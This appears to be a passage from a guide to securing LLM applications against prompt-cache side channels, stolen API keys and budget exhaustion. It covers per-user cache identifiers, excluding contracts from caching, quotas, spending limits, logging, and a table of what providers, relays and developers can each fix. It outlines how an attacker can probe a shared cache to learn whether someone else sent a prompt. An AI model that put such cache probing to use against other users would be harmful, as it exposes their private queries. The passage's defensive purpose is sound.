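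NVIDIA's example is a travel assistant that adds the date after each question. An attacker could type "Build me a vacation itinerary for Orlando in August", followed by a date in the assistant's own format. A cache hit would suggest that someone had asked that question on that date. If the assistant puts an identifier before each question, the attacker's prompt no longer matches anyone else's.

The identifier should be hard to guess, contain no personal information and change from time to time. If it changes with every session, users can't reuse their own text from earlier sessions. It doesn't have to stay secret as long as the application always inserts it, because Bob's text then follows his own identifier even if he knows Alice's. But someone with a stolen key could send any prompt, including one with Alice's identifier if they knew it.

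Sun and colleagues consider a visible marker a fallback. Their markers took up 17 to 24 tokens. In one set of local tasks, adding a marker reduced correct results from 100 out of 100 to 79 or 85, depending on the format. A trial of 48 requests to a commercial model found no harm from the marker itself. Developers should check the effect on their own tasks.

#### Leaving private text out of the cache

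On GPT-5.6 and later models, a developer can choose where in a prompt OpenAI stops caching. Anthropic's Messages API caches only the text that a request marks for caching, except that it automatically caches the results of some tools, such as web search. The application that summarises contracts could therefore cache its instructions but not the contracts, so the second law firm would have no cached contract to find.

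This works well if users ask one question about each document, because they would rarely reuse the cached text. But a lawyer who asks 20 questions about one contract would pay the full price for its text each time. It is cheaper to put an identifier for the law firm before the contract in the prompt and cache the contract. On OpenAI, the developer can also add a separate cache key for each firm.

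### Keys, quotas and logs

Separating caches doesn't stop one user from using up the application's allowance, or a thief from using its key.

A developer can protect an API key by keeping it on the server. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists two more protections from May 2026. A server can exchange proof of its identity for a short-lived token, which avoids storing a long-lived key. A project can also accept requests only from approved network addresses, which makes a stolen key much less useful elsewhere.

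Agents that call other services need the same protection. Kenney and colleagues tested their company's own product, in which a trusted component adds credentials outside the agent's reach. A call to GitHub succeeded, but the agent's code couldn't find the credential in the places they checked. Three unrelated sites didn't receive it either. The agent could still misuse the access that the credential provides, so they recommend checking each user's permissions outside the model. If the airline's chatbot uses one database credential to look up every traveller's bookings, the server must check that a booking belongs to the traveller who asked.

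OpenAI doesn't limit an application's users individually, so the developer has to, by requiring logins and setting a quota for each account. If the airline let each traveller send at most 10 requests a minute, a script that sent 5,000 in a minute from one account would get only 10 through. Using up 700 spare requests a minute would take 70 accounts.

Such a limit needs a login, or another identity that is hard to replace, and it should cover tokens as well as requests.

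Since July 2026, OpenAI has let customers set a monthly spending limit, after which it refuses requests. The limit can cover an organisation or a project, and OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* also describes a limit for a single key. OpenAI warns that spending can slightly exceed the limit because enforcement isn't instantaneous. Its spending alerts only send a notification.

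A small spending limit for each user keeps one person from using up the application's monthly cap and taking the service offline for everyone. If that cap is $3,000 and each user can spend $1 a day, one account can use only about 1% of the budget.

When Anthropic (2024) introduced workspaces, it suggested separate ones for development, final testing and the public service, each with its own spending and rate limits. If a development key leaks from a programmer's laptop, it then can't use up the public service's budget.

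The developer needs to log which user sent each request, which upstream credential and cache namespace it used, how many tokens it took, and whether the software retried it on another route. OpenAI has reported usage by key since August 2026, which makes these records easier to check. Kenney and colleagues advise removing credentials from logs but keeping identifiers that link related events. The developer usually doesn't need to log full prompts, and storing them creates more private text to protect.

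NVIDIA also recommends watching for many nearly identical prompts. This may catch someone who is reconstructing a text word by word, but it can easily miss a membership test.

### Who can fix what?

| Party | What they can do | What they can't do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Enforce a namespace, state whether it also hides timing, and report which cache domain a request used | Tell an application's users apart without labels |
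| Relay | Carry each customer's identity on every route, refuse unsafe fallbacks, or turn off caching where the provider allows it | Make the provider enforce the separation |
| Developer | Label users, arrange prompts safely, protect keys and set quotas | See what a relay or provider does with the labels, except by testing |
| Relay customer | Use their own provider key and avoid routes that fall back to the relay's | Protect requests that use the relay's credentials |

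Providers keep organisations' caches separate but have offered relays few ways to separate customers within an organisation, so providers and relays can each hold the other responsible. Fahey therefore asks relays to separate their users and providers to offer finer divisions.

Sun and colleagues put more of the responsibility on the relay, which knows who its customers are and should refuse a request if it can't keep them apart. They think lightweight namespaces that providers enforce would make up for the shortage of organisations and workspaces.

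A relay can leave private text out of the cache on OpenAI's recent models and Anthropic's Messages API, but its customers lose discounts of 90% or more when they reuse that text. A relay that keeps a shared cache to save that money should at least tell its customers that others may be able to detect what they send.
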